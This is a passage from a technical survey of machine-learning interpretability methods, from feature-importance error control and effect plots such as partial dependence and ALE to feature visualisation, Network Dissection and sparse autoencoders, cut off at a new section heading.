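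Suppose eight features score 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, −3 and 2, and the analyst permits a false discovery rate of 20%. At t = 4, the ratio is (1 + 0)/6 = 0.17, so the procedure selects the first six features. Lowering t to 3 would add the −3 to the count in the numerator and raise the ratio to (1 + 1)/6 = 0.33. If the analyst permitted only 10%, the procedure would select nothing, because the 1 in the numerator means it must select at least ten features or none. It is therefore better suited to data with thousands of genes than to a loan application with few features.

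Knockoffs need only one round of training, with twice as many features. The copies are hard to make because each must fit the joint distribution of all the others. Swapping a feature with its copy must also flip the sign of that feature's score and leave all the other scores unchanged. Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that feeding copies to an existing model and recording the rise in loss breaks this rule.

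### Semi-knockoffs

Their own method works on an already trained model and doesn't need a separate test set. An ordinary conditional replacement gives a biased comparison on training data, because the model was trained on the real values and not on the replacements. Semi-knockoffs instead compare two replacements, neither of which was used in training.

1. Train one regression to predict the feature from the other features, and another to predict it from the other features and the outcome.
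2. Add shuffled residuals to each regression's predictions. Every case now has a blind replacement, made without the outcome, and an informed replacement, made with it.
3. Run the existing model on both versions and record both losses for every case.
4. Apply the sign test, which counts how often each loss is larger, or the Wilcoxon test, which also takes account of the size of the differences.

For yes-or-no features, the regressions predict probabilities and the analyst draws the replacements at random. In the invented town, 80% of people in North have high incomes, so a blind replacement gives any borrower there a high income 80% of the time. Only 44% of the borrowers in North who defaulted have high incomes, and the informed replacement uses that figure. For these defaulters, the model that uses only income has an expected squared error of 0.83 with the blind replacement and 0.71 with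 the informed one, which shows that income matters.

For postcode, the outcome makes no difference. A borrower with a high income lives in North 80% of the time whether she defaulted or not. The two replacements have the same distribution, so neither loss tends to be larger.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the p-values are valid for any sample size and any model, and that a variant with the knockoff threshold controls the false discovery rate. Both proofs assume that the analyst knows the two regressions exactly, but in practice they have to be estimated. For useless features, the authors prove that the two distributions of losses converge as the estimates improve, but they only conjecture that the error rates are then controlled. The guarantee for real data is therefore weaker than the finite-sample control claimed for the method.

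### One model, a training procedure or the population

A confidence interval can be correct but measure a different quantity from the one the analyst wants to estimate. In *xplainfi*, Burk and colleagues therefore ask the analyst to choose a target before computing an error rate.

- For one fixed model, the uncertainty comes from the limited number of test cases. The software compares losses case by case on a single test set.
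- For a training procedure, the software retrains on many random splits of the data and measures how much the scores vary.
- For the population, the analyst needs the best possible prediction function. The usual substitute is a strong procedure, such as a combination of several kinds of model, after which the calculation is much the same as for a training procedure.

Random splits share most of their cases, so their scores are not independent. The ordinary formula divides the variance of the scores by the number of splits, so a lender could make the interval as narrow as it liked by splitting the same loans repeatedly. Burk and colleagues use a corrected t-test, which replaces 1/J with 1/J + (test cases/training cases), where J is the number of splits. With the recommended 25 splits and 90% of the data for training, the correction nearly doubles the width of the interval. With 1,000 splits,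 the uncorrected interval would be less than a tenth as wide as the corrected one.

The software warns users who run fewer than 10 splits. It also allows the corrected test for LOCO, although Burk and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how well it works there. They leave out intervals for SAGE because it is unclear how often the available ones contain the true value.

Even a well-calibrated interval for a training procedure does not account for the gap between that procedure's predictions and the best possible ones. If every model in the collection misses the same interaction, the results will agree across splits, and the population interval will be narrow and wrong.

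### Testing the order of a ranking

Readers often care more about the order of the features than about their scores. A biologist with money to study three genes, for example, wants to pick the three most important. But two features can both have scores significantly above zero even when the data don't show which score is larger.

One can compare every pair of features and correct for the number of comparisons. Twenty features make 190 pairs, so a simple correction would require each p-value to be below 0.0003. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) avoid this correction by testing only the observed order, while accounting for the top feature having been chosen because it scored highest.

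Their null hypothesis for the top feature is that at least one other feature is really as important or more so. To compare the winner with a rival, they ask how surprising its score would be if the two were equally important, given that it had won. When the two scores have the same standard error, s, and no third feature comes close, the formula reduces to

p = 2 × [1 − Φ((winner's score − rival's score) / (s√2))]

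where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The winner's place is secure if its largest p-value against any rival is below 0.05. The analyst then tests the runner-up against the features below it, and continues down the ranking until a test fails.

Suppose income scores 0.30, loan size 0.16 and postcode 0.12, each with a standard error of 0.04. Comparing income with loan size gives a p-value of 0.013, and comparing it with postcode gives 0.0015, so the lender can report that income ranks first. Comparing loan size with postcode gives 0.48, so their order could easily be due to chance. Another version of the test checks whether the top few features rank above the rest, regardless of their order among themselves.

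The theory assumes that the scores are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, with known standard errors. Scores computed from the same cases are often correlated, but Goldwasser and Hooker report that the tests remained valid and somewhat conservative in their experiments.

When the uncertainty comes from random sampling in the calculation, as with Shapley values, an analyst can reduce it by sampling more. But stopping as soon as an ordinary test becomes significant produces too many false positives, because each repeated test is another chance to get one. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore adapt the sequential probability ratio test, which allows for repeated looks. The analyst compares the likelihood of the data under the observed order with their likelihood under the null hypothesis, and stops sampling when the ratio passes a limit fixed in advance.

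More sampling can settle how features rank by Shapley value for one model, and more test cases can settle how they rank by LOCO score for one set of trained models. Either ranking could still change if the lender retrained on different loans.

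## The case for plots: how predictions change with a feature

Even when a feature ranking passes every test, a high score for income does not show a lender whether risk falls steadily as income rises or drops all at once at 30,000, or whether income matters only for large loans. Ghorbani, Berenbaum and colleagues (2021) complain in *Beyond Importance Scores* that the most informative picture these scores can give is a bar chart, which does not show how features interact. The alternative is to plot the prediction as a curve against the feature.

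For a linear model, the curve is a straight line whose slope is the feature's coefficient. Analysts who fit linear models with a penalty on large coefficients often plot coefficient paths, which show how each coefficient moves away from zero as the penalty weakens. Murdoch and colleagues warn against interpreting the non-zero coefficients if a small change in the data changes which ones are non-zero.

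The curve for a forest or a neural network can have any shape, and it is harder to compute because the effect of one feature may depend on the others.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

Partial dependence, which Friedman introduced in 2001, averages over the other features. To find the height of the curve at an income of 40,000, the analyst sets every borrower's income to 40,000, leaves the rest of each record alone, runs the model on the altered records and averages the predictions. Repeating this for other incomes gives the rest of the curve:

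PD(x) = (1/n) × Σ over cases i of f(x, other features of case i)

The curve estimates what the model would predict on average if everyone in the population had the value x and nothing else about them changed.

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) plot the same predictions without averaging them. Each case gets its own line, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, and the partial dependence curve is the average of these lines.

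The difference matters for a model as simple as f = x₁ × x₂, where x₂ is −1 for half the cases and +1 for the other half.

| x₁ | Prediction if x₂ = −1 | Prediction if x₂ = +1 | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The individual curves slope in opposite directions, and their average is flat. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that the model ignores x₁. Permutation importance avoids this mistake. If the outcome really is the product, shuffling x₁ raises the squared error by twice the variance of x₁. A high importance score with a flat partial dependence curve therefore suggests an interaction.

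This is the main objection to partial dependence, and the problem also occurs with real data. Goldstein and colleagues modelled a clinical trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. On average, the model predicted about the same result for both treatments, but switching an individual patient's treatment changed the predicted score by between −3 and +3 points on a standard depression scale, a spread of almost 20% of the observed range. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

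A flexible model trained on 156 patients might have learned that pattern from noise. Goldstein and colleagues therefore devised a visual test.

1. Fit a model in which the treatment has the same effect on everyone.
2. Create 19 artificial data sets by adding randomly altered residuals to that model's predictions. Any interaction with the treatment in these data is due to chance.
3. Train the original kind of model on each data set and draw its individual curves.
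4. Hide the real plot among the 19 others and ask somebody to pick the one that looks different.

If there is no interaction, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so a correct choice has a p-value of 0.05. The real plot was easy to identify in the depression data. In another example, on how acidity affects white wine quality, Goldstein and colleagues found only modest evidence of an interaction.

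Individual curves are less useful for large data sets because overlapping lines hide one another, as *VINE* (2019) points out. Shifting all the curves to start at zero makes their shapes easier to compare, and colouring them by a second feature can show what separates the rising lines from the falling ones. An analyst can also plot the curves' slopes, which coincide for all cases if the feature has no interactions.

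Another remedy is to divide the data into regions where the individual curves are more alike and draw an average for each region. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) mentions two methods that do this, REPID and GADGET. In the product model, dividing the cases by x₂ gives two straight lines, each correct for every case in its region.

### Accumulated local effects

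Setting everyone's income to the same value can also create records that would never occur. Averaging the predictions for borrowers who really have each value avoids this, but it mixes up the effects of related features. In the invented town, a model that uses only income predicts an average risk of 9% in North and 21% in South. A plot of those averages would show a large effect of postcode, which the model never uses.

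*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) avoids this by averaging changes in the prediction. Its method, accumulated local effects (ALE), has four steps.

1. Bins: divide the feature's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of cases in each.
2. Local differences: for each case in an interval, predict once with the feature at the upper end and once at the lower end, and subtract the second prediction from the first. Average these differences over the interval.
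3. Accumulation: starting from the lowest interval, add up the averages to get the height of the curve at each point.
4. Centring: subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

As a formula, this is

ALE(x) = Σ over intervals k up to x of (average of [f(upper end, other features) − f(lower end, other features)] over the cases in k) − constant

The subtraction in the second step removes the effects that other features have on their own. The feature's value also changes only within each case's own interval, so the altered records stay close to real ones. If the model has no interactions, ALE and partial dependence both recover the feature's effect, apart from a constant.

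When features interact, the two curves can differ. Suppose that x₁ in the product model is spread evenly between −2 and 2, and that x₂ is still −1 half the time but now has the same sign as x₁ in 80% of cases, whether x₁ is negative or positive. In the lowest interval, where x₁ is negative, raising x₁ by 1 lowers the prediction by 1 for the 80% of cases with x₂ = −1 and raises it by 1 for the rest, so the average difference is −0.6.

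| Interval of x₁ | Average difference | Running total at upper end | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The ALE curve is V-shaped, falling from 0.6 at −2 to −0.6 at zero and then rising again, while the partial dependence curve is still flat. Neither describes any actual case, because every individual curve is a straight line. The left side of the V comes mostly from cases whose predictions fall as x₁ rises, and the right side mostly from cases whose predictions rise. An ALE curve adds up average local effects, each estimated from the cases near that value, so it does not show what would happen to one borrower whose income moved across the whole range.

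Apley discusses a similar example and doubts that either curve means much on its own when features are correlated and interact strongly. ALE also has the averaging problem, since its curve would be flat too if x₂ were unrelated to x₁.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, square the local differences before averaging them into importance scores, so that opposite effects no longer cancel. One score, half the average squared difference, is 0.5 in the example above. Halving the width of the intervals would reduce it to 0.125, so they also propose a version that divides each difference by the width of its interval.

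ALE is much faster to compute than partial dependence because it takes two predictions per case, however many intervals there are, while partial dependence takes one per case for every point on the curve. Apley compared them on census records for 30,162 people, using a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. The two methods gave nearly identical curves, but each curve took about 9 seconds with ALE and about 9 minutes with partial dependence. The predicted chance of a high income rose with age until about 50 and then declined. It also rose with working hours, up to about 50 hours a week.

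### Errors in the curve

The spread of the individual curves shows how much predictions vary between cases, not how precisely their average is estimated. In the product model, collecting more cases makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't bring the curves closer together. For one fixed model, the standard error of a partial dependence curve at a given point is the standard deviation of the individual predictions there, divided by the square root of the number of cases. At x₁ = 1 in the product model, the standard error is 0.1 with 100 cases and 0.01 with 10,000.

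That calculation leaves out the uncertainty from training. To show it, an analyst can retrain the model on other samples and draw all the resulting curves, or a band that covers most of them. Apley drew the curves from 50 neural networks, each trained on a new simulated data set.

Heiß and colleagues compare a model's curve with the one the true relationship would produce, and divide the average squared error into four parts.

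- Model bias: the training procedure tends to produce models that are wrong in the same direction.
- Estimation bias: the calculation gives the wrong curve for the model on average, for instance because some ALE intervals are empty or too wide.
- Model variance: a different training sample would produce a different model.
- Estimation variance: the analyst averages over a limited number of cases.

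The estimation variance of a partial dependence curve is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of cases. For an ALE curve, it is roughly proportional to K/n, where K is the number of intervals, because each local difference uses only the cases in one interval. If the feature has no interactions in the model, the variance of both curves is negligible once they are centred and there is enough data.

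Analysts disagree about whether to compute these curves on the training data or on held-out data. Held-out data are safer in theory, but Heiß and colleagues found in simulations that using the training data added almost no bias, even when the models overfitted. Using held-out data did more harm because the set was smaller. They also tried cross-validation, which trains five models, computes each model's curve on the fifth of the data it was not trained on, and averages the five curves. The table gives the variance of the curves for one feature, using overfitted boosted trees and 1,250 cases.

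| Data used for the curve | Partial dependence | ALE |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Held-out 20% | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Cross-validation | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The training data caused far more trouble for impurity importance than for effect curves. One likely reason is that effect curves use only the model's predictions, without comparing them with the outcomes.

A narrow band can still miss the true curve. For another feature in the same simulation, correlated at 0.9 with the first, well-tuned boosted trees produced partial dependence curves with an average squared error of 0.30 on held-out data. Variance accounted for only 0.01 of this, so the curves from repeated training would have been similar but wrong. The corresponding error for ALE was 0.05. These simulations covered only two kinds of model and a handful of features, so the figures may not hold for larger problems.

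### Finding interactions

Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, from 2008, measures how much of two features' joint effect comes from their interaction. It compares the partial dependence surface for both features together with the two separate curves, after centring all three at zero:

H²(j, k) = Σ over cases [PD(j, k) − PD(j) − PD(k)]² / Σ over cases PD(j, k)²

Without an interaction, the surface is the sum of the two curves and H² is 0. In the product model with independent features and x₁ centred at zero, both curves are flat, so H² is 1. For the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with both features independently −1 or +1, the surface has variance 3. Subtracting the two curves leaves variance 1, so H² is 1/3.

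Because H² is a proportion, two features that barely affect the predictions can still have an H² near 1. H² also takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 borrowers, the surface alone can require a million predictions, since the analyst has to average over all 1,000 records at each borrower's pair of values.

H² doesn't show the form of the interaction, so an analyst still needs to plot it. The version of ALE for pairs of features plots the interaction without the features' separate effects. In Apley's census example, increasing the working week from 35 to 80 hours lowers the interaction surface by 0.5 in log-odds for 75-year-olds. Their predicted chance of a high income still rises, because adding back the separate effect of hours gives a net increase of about 0.6.

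Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 features form 1,140 groups of three. Basu, Kumbier and colleagues instead search for features that occur together along the decision paths of a forest (*iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, 2017).

1. Train a random forest and record each feature's impurity importance.
2. Train another forest that favours the important features when it draws candidates for each split. Repeat this several times.
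3. List the features on the path that each case follows through each tree. Choose several paths at random from cases in the class of interest, and keep only the features that appear on all of them. Do this many times to collect candidate combinations.
4. Repeat the search on bootstrap samples. A combination's stability score is the share of samples in which it turns up.

The third step quickly eliminates rare combinations. A combination that appears on 80% of paths has a 33% chance of appearing on all five randomly chosen paths, while one that appears on 20% has a 0.03% chance.

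Basu and colleagues applied the method to 7,809 DNA sequences from fruit-fly embryos to predict which were active enhancers, sequences that help switch genes on. The inputs were measurements of the proteins bound to the DNA and of chemical changes to the proteins that package it. The search found 20 pairs of gene-regulating proteins with stability scores above 0.5, and earlier research had reported physical interactions for 80% of these pairs.

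The 80% measures agreement with earlier research. Biologists have studied these proteins intensively, so how impressive the figure is depends on how many of the other possible pairs had similar support. The forest's predictions were less accurate than the 80% might suggest. On the 3,897 test sequences, the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.5, where a perfect model would score 1. At the threshold Basu and colleagues chose, 71% of the sequences it classified as active were active.

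Features can share a decision path even if their effects are only additive, and Basu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish additive effects from true interactions. They therefore plotted some of the combinations on the test data. When binding of the protein Krüppel was below its median, fewer than 10% of sequences were active, whatever the binding levels of two other proteins, Giant and Zelda. When Krüppel binding was above its median, up to 60% of sequences were active where Giant and Zelda binding were also high. This suggests that some enhancers need all three proteins, which biologists could test by experiment.

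## The case for pictures: what filters and neurons respond to

A plot of predicted risk against income works because a lender already knows what income is, whereas a single pixel has no such meaning. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a network 150,528 numbers. A reader would learn almost nothing from a curve of the prediction "dog" against the amount of green in one pixel, since the dog could be anywhere in the picture. Tokens, the words and word fragments that language models take as input, are little better, because their meaning depends on context, as "bank" does after "river" or "savings".

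Researchers who favour pictures therefore try to explain the quantities that a network computes on the way to its prediction, such as the output of a unit that responds to fur. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that importance scores for pixels show where the evidence lies in an image but not what it is. A high score for a dog's ear could mean that the network responds to the ear's shape, its colour or the texture of its fur.

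### Filters and their weights

Much of the early work concerns convolutional networks, which process an image with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. Like a hidden unit, it computes a weighted sum of its inputs, in this case the pixels under the grid, and applies an activation function, usually ReLU. The result is the filter's activation at that position, and the activations at all positions form a map.

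A 3 by 3 filter might have weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 in the right. In a greyscale image where black is 0 and white is 1, the weighted sum of the pixels is 3 where the left column is black and the right column is white. Where all the pixels are the same shade, the sum is 0. Where the left column is white and the right is black, the sum is −3, which ReLU turns into 0. The filter therefore responds to vertical edges that are dark on the left and light on the right.

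The second layer applies its filters to the first layer's maps instead of the pixels, so these filters can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. Depending on the method, the unit under study is either the activation at one position or a channel, which is the whole map from one filter.

A first-layer filter has a red, a green and a blue weight at each position, so an analyst can display it as a tiny colour picture. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used such pictures to find faults. During training, a few of their network's 96 first-layer filters came to dominate the rest, so Zeiler and Fergus capped the size of each filter's weights. They also plotted the first-layer filters of the network that set a record in the 2012 ImageNet image classification contest. Many responded to very fine or very coarse patterns, and few to anything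 in between. Pictures of the network's second layer contained spurious patterns, which they traced to the first-layer filters moving four pixels at a time. They shrank these filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them two pixels at a time, and the new network classified images more accurately.

These plots are hard to read beyond the first layer. A second-layer filter in the network has 96 weights at each position, one for each first-layer map, and there is no natural way to show 96 numbers as a colour.

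### Collecting the strongest examples

For a deeper unit, an analyst can run many images through the network, record the unit's highest activation in each, and display the images with the highest values. Zeiler and Fergus showed the top nine, each cropped to the patch that could have affected the unit.

The examples are real images, and they can reveal variety that a single picture would miss. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, note that an analyst can also look at images that activate the unit moderately. However, each patch includes everything in that part of the image, so if all nine show sheep on grass, the unit might respond to the sheep or the grass. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, point out that the dataset may also contain no clear example of what the unit responds to.

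To separate the cause of an activation from its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus projected the activation back to the pixels.

1. Run an image through the network. Where the network pools, keeping only the highest activation in each small block, record the position of that activation.
2. In the layer under study, set every activation except the chosen one to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by putting each value back in its recorded position.
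4. Apply ReLU, then apply the layer's own filters in reverse. This reconstructs the activity in the layer below that led to the chosen activation.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each lower layer until the result is an image.

The nine patches for one unit in the fifth layer appeared to have little in common, but the projections showed that the unit responded to the grass in the background. The projections also showed corners and simple combinations of edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dogs' faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth.

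Zeiler and Fergus checked some of the projections by sliding a grey square over the image. The unit's activation dropped sharply when the square covered the region the projection had picked out. In one photograph of a car, the most active unit in the fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the network's prediction was most sensitive to the wheel. An accurate picture of what a unit responds to may therefore be a poor guide to what the prediction depends on.

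### Synthesising an image

The projection still starts from a real photograph. Another method, which Zhu and Cangelosi trace to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009, creates an image from scratch to activate the unit as strongly as possible:

x* = the image x that maximises a(x) − λ × R(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ is the penalty's weight. Because the network is differentiable, an analyst can search for the image by gradient ascent.

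1. Start from random noise.
2. Compute the gradient of a(x) − λ × R(x) with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each pixel value a small step in the direction of its gradient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often several hundred times or more.

Training uses the same kind of gradient to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

To study a whole channel, the analyst maximises the activations across its map. For a class, the analyst should maximise the raw score rather than the probability. The network computes probabilities by comparing the scores of all the classes, so an image can raise the probability of "ladybird" just by lowering the scores of the other classes.

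Without the penalty, the result looks like noise, even though it activates the unit strongly. One reason is that tiny changes add up across a large image. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the gradient for each value averages 0.01 in size. Moving all 150,528 values by 0.01 in the right direction, which a person would barely notice, raises the activation by about 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15. For a patch of 10 by 10 pixels to produce the same rise, each value would have to change by 5, which is impossible. The search therefore raises the activation more by adding a faint pattern across the whole image than by drawing a recognisable object.

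The network's structure makes the pattern worse. When filters move several pixels at a time, some pixels fall under more filter positions than others, which produces a checkerboard in the gradient. Olah and colleagues connect these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them, but they say they do not fully understand why the patterns form.

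### What the regularisers do

Any device that steers the search away from such noise is a regulariser. Olah and colleagues describe three families of them.

Frequency penalties discourage rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. If R(x) is the sum of squared differences between neighbours, a checkerboard of black and white pixels adds 1 to R(x) for every pair, while a smooth fade from black to white over 100 pixels adds about 0.0001 per pair. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect, but both methods also discourage genuine edges.

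Transformation robustness changes the image slightly before each step, for example by shifting or rotating it. A noise pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect when the image moves, but a picture of an eye does not. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps for most of their images. At each step, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

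Learned priors restrict the search to images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate. They produce the most realistic pictures, but make it hard to tell which details came from the model under study and which came from the second network.

Without a regulariser, the image reflects only the model but is unreadable, while with a very strong one, the method amounts to searching the dataset again and brings back the dataset's misleading correlations.

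Olah and colleagues also use a Fourier transform to describe the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine. They rescale the waves so that the fine ones no longer dominate each step of the search, then adjust the waves instead of the pixels. This changes the path of the search but not the score it maximises.

Fel and colleagues found that this recipe fails on newer and larger networks, including vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The pictures it produced for one transformer contained far more fine detail than natural photographs do. Each wave has a magnitude, or strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. Their remedy, magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), fixes every magnitude at the average for natural photographs and adjusts only the phases. The search therefore cannot add noise by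 strengthening the fine waves, but it can shift the waves to form edges where their peaks line up. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so this still leaves plenty of freedom to draw shapes. MACO also needs only two transformations, random cropping and a little added noise.

Fel and colleagues synthesised images for 500 ImageNet classes and ran six other classifiers on them. For one transformer's images, these classifiers identified the intended class in an average of 81% of those made with MACO, compared with 40% of those made with the older method. In a separate study, volunteers predicted a unit's responses better with MACO images than with the older kind.

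Agreement from other classifiers shows that an image looks like its class, but doesn't show what this network uses to recognise that class. If a network recognised sharks by the blue water around them, an accurate picture of what it uses might contain no shark, and other classifiers would score it badly. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that exposing this kind of reliance may require images that depart from the natural spectrum. They also found that more natural images activated the class less. Removing the cropping and noise raised the average class score from about 5 to 11.7, but made the images less realistic.

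### One picture or several

A single synthesised image can mislead by showing only one of the things that activate a unit. Olah and colleagues describe an image that seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. They then synthesised several images together, adding a term that rewards differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. The photographs that activated the unit most supported this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

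Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a progression across layers from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects, similar to what Zeiler and Fergus found. Zhu and Cangelosi report much the same for MobileNet, a small convolutional network. Its early units produced edges and stripes, its middle units honeycombs and grids, and its later units shapes resembling fur, eyes and flowers. The pictures for a vision transformer were more diffuse and lacked clear boundaries.

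Some units do not fit any single description. Olah and colleagues show one that responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars. They conclude that individual neurons may be the wrong things to explain.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

Describing thousands of pictures by eye is slow, and two people may describe the same picture differently. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the job with a collection of images whose pixels are labelled with more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours.

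1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the pixels where the activation is above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare the marked pixels with the labelled ones across the whole dataset.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU):

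IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

Suppose the images contain a million pixels and the unit marks 5,000 of them. Lamps cover 4,000 pixels, including 1,500 that the unit marks. The IoU for "lamp" is 1,500 / (5,000 + 4,000 − 1,500) = 0.20. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, and label it with the concept that scores highest.

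*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this threshold as surprisingly low. In the lamp example, an overlap of about 350 pixels would be enough, even though 93% of the marked pixels would lie outside any lamp. Chance, however, would produce an overlap of only about 20 pixels. The score also penalises large concepts. If sky covered 100,000 pixels, a unit that marked only sky would have an IoU of just 0.05. A low score can therefore mean that the unit responds to many other things, or that it responds to a small part of a common one.

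The method can find only the concepts in its collection. It measures where a unit is active but does not test how the rest of the network uses the unit's output.

Bau and colleagues also used their score to test whether individual units are easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. Earlier research had suggested that they are not, which would make labelling single units arbitrary. They took the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, and used a mathematical rotation to replace them with 256 random mixtures. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it and make exactly the same predictions. But the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. At least in that network, training had aligned single units with recognisable concepts far more often than chance would.

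### Cells that keep track of text

For text, an analyst can colour each character according to a unit's activation instead of synthesising an image. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* for networks that read text one character at a time and predict the next. They trained the networks on *War and Peace* and on the Linux source code.

The networks were LSTMs, which carry information forward in memory cells. At each character, a cell's value changes according to

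new value = f × old value + i × g

where f controls how much of the old value the cell keeps, g is a candidate for new content, and i controls how much of that content to add. A cell could track quotations by setting i and g to 1 at an opening quotation mark, keeping f at 1 and i at 0 inside the quotation, and setting both f and i to 0 at the closing mark.

Karpathy and colleagues found cells that behaved like this. One was active inside quotations. Another tracked the position in the line, starting high and falling with each character until the line ended. In the Linux code, some cells were active inside comments, and one became more active as the indentation deepened.

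The quotation cell worked over about 230 characters, although each training update used a stretch of only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell learned from short quotations and generalised to longer ones. Their displays are selected examples, so they show that such cells exist, but not how common they are.

### Sparse autoencoders

Today's language models also have neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual hypothesis for this, called superposition. A layer may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, which is a pattern of activation across many neurons.

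Two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are evenly spaced around a circle. The last three columns of the table show how well the activations match each direction, with negative matches set to zero.

| Text contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | French direction | Code direction | Poetry direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
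| Poetry | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each direction stands for one concept, although neither neuron does on its own. This works only if the concepts rarely occur together. When code and poetry are both present, their activations add up to −1 and 0, which matches the code and poetry directions at only half strength each.

In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns them from the model's activations. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe it as two functions:

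c = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂c + b₂

Here x is the list of activations in one layer for one token, and c is a much longer list of strengths, one for each learned direction. The columns of W₂ are the directions, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x by adding them together. Training minimises

(squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (number of non-zero strengths)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few directions at a time. Without the second term, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations from mixtures that are no easier to understand than the neurons. If λ is too large, the autoencoder drops real information.

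Early versions penalised the sum of the strengths instead of the number of nonzero strengths, which also shrinks the strengths of directions that should be active. McDougall and colleagues use a function σ that sets strengths below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. They also penalise directions that are active too often. Because a direction can help rebuild the activations without affecting the model's output, they adjust some of the autoencoders so that the model's predictions change little when x̂ replaces x.

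Sparse autoencoders can also improve pictures. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) identified the six neurons that contributed most to an image classifier's prediction and used MACO to synthesise an image that activated them together. A vision transformer put the new image in the same class as the original 11% of the time, compared with 99% when they used six sparse autoencoder directions instead of neurons. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the same change lowered the rate from 92% to 83%. These results would make sense if convolutional units are already fairly well aligned with concepts, as Bau and colleagues found, and transformer neurons are not.

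### The display for each direction

A learned direction comes without a name, so researchers inspect it on a page that typically has four parts.

- Top-activating texts: the passages in which the direction is strongest, with each token shaded by its strength.
- Activation histogram: how often the direction is active and at what strengths. If most of its activations are weak, the top texts may be unrepresentative.
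- Promoted tokens: the tokens that the direction makes more likely as the next output. The software multiplies the direction by the model's output weights for each token and lists the highest results. This leaves out any effect that passes through later layers, so it is less informative for directions early in the model.
- Description: a short label, such as "references to overdue payments", written by another language model that has read the top texts.

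The first two parts show what activates a direction, and the promoted tokens show part of its effect. A direction labelled "overdue payments" might promote "arrears" and "default". If it promoted unrelated words, an analyst would have reason to doubt the label.

Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B* is a public collection of such displays for one of Google's open models, with searchable descriptions. Many users will read only the descriptions. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests how accurate they remain when the language, script or wording changes.

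### Practice at the laboratories

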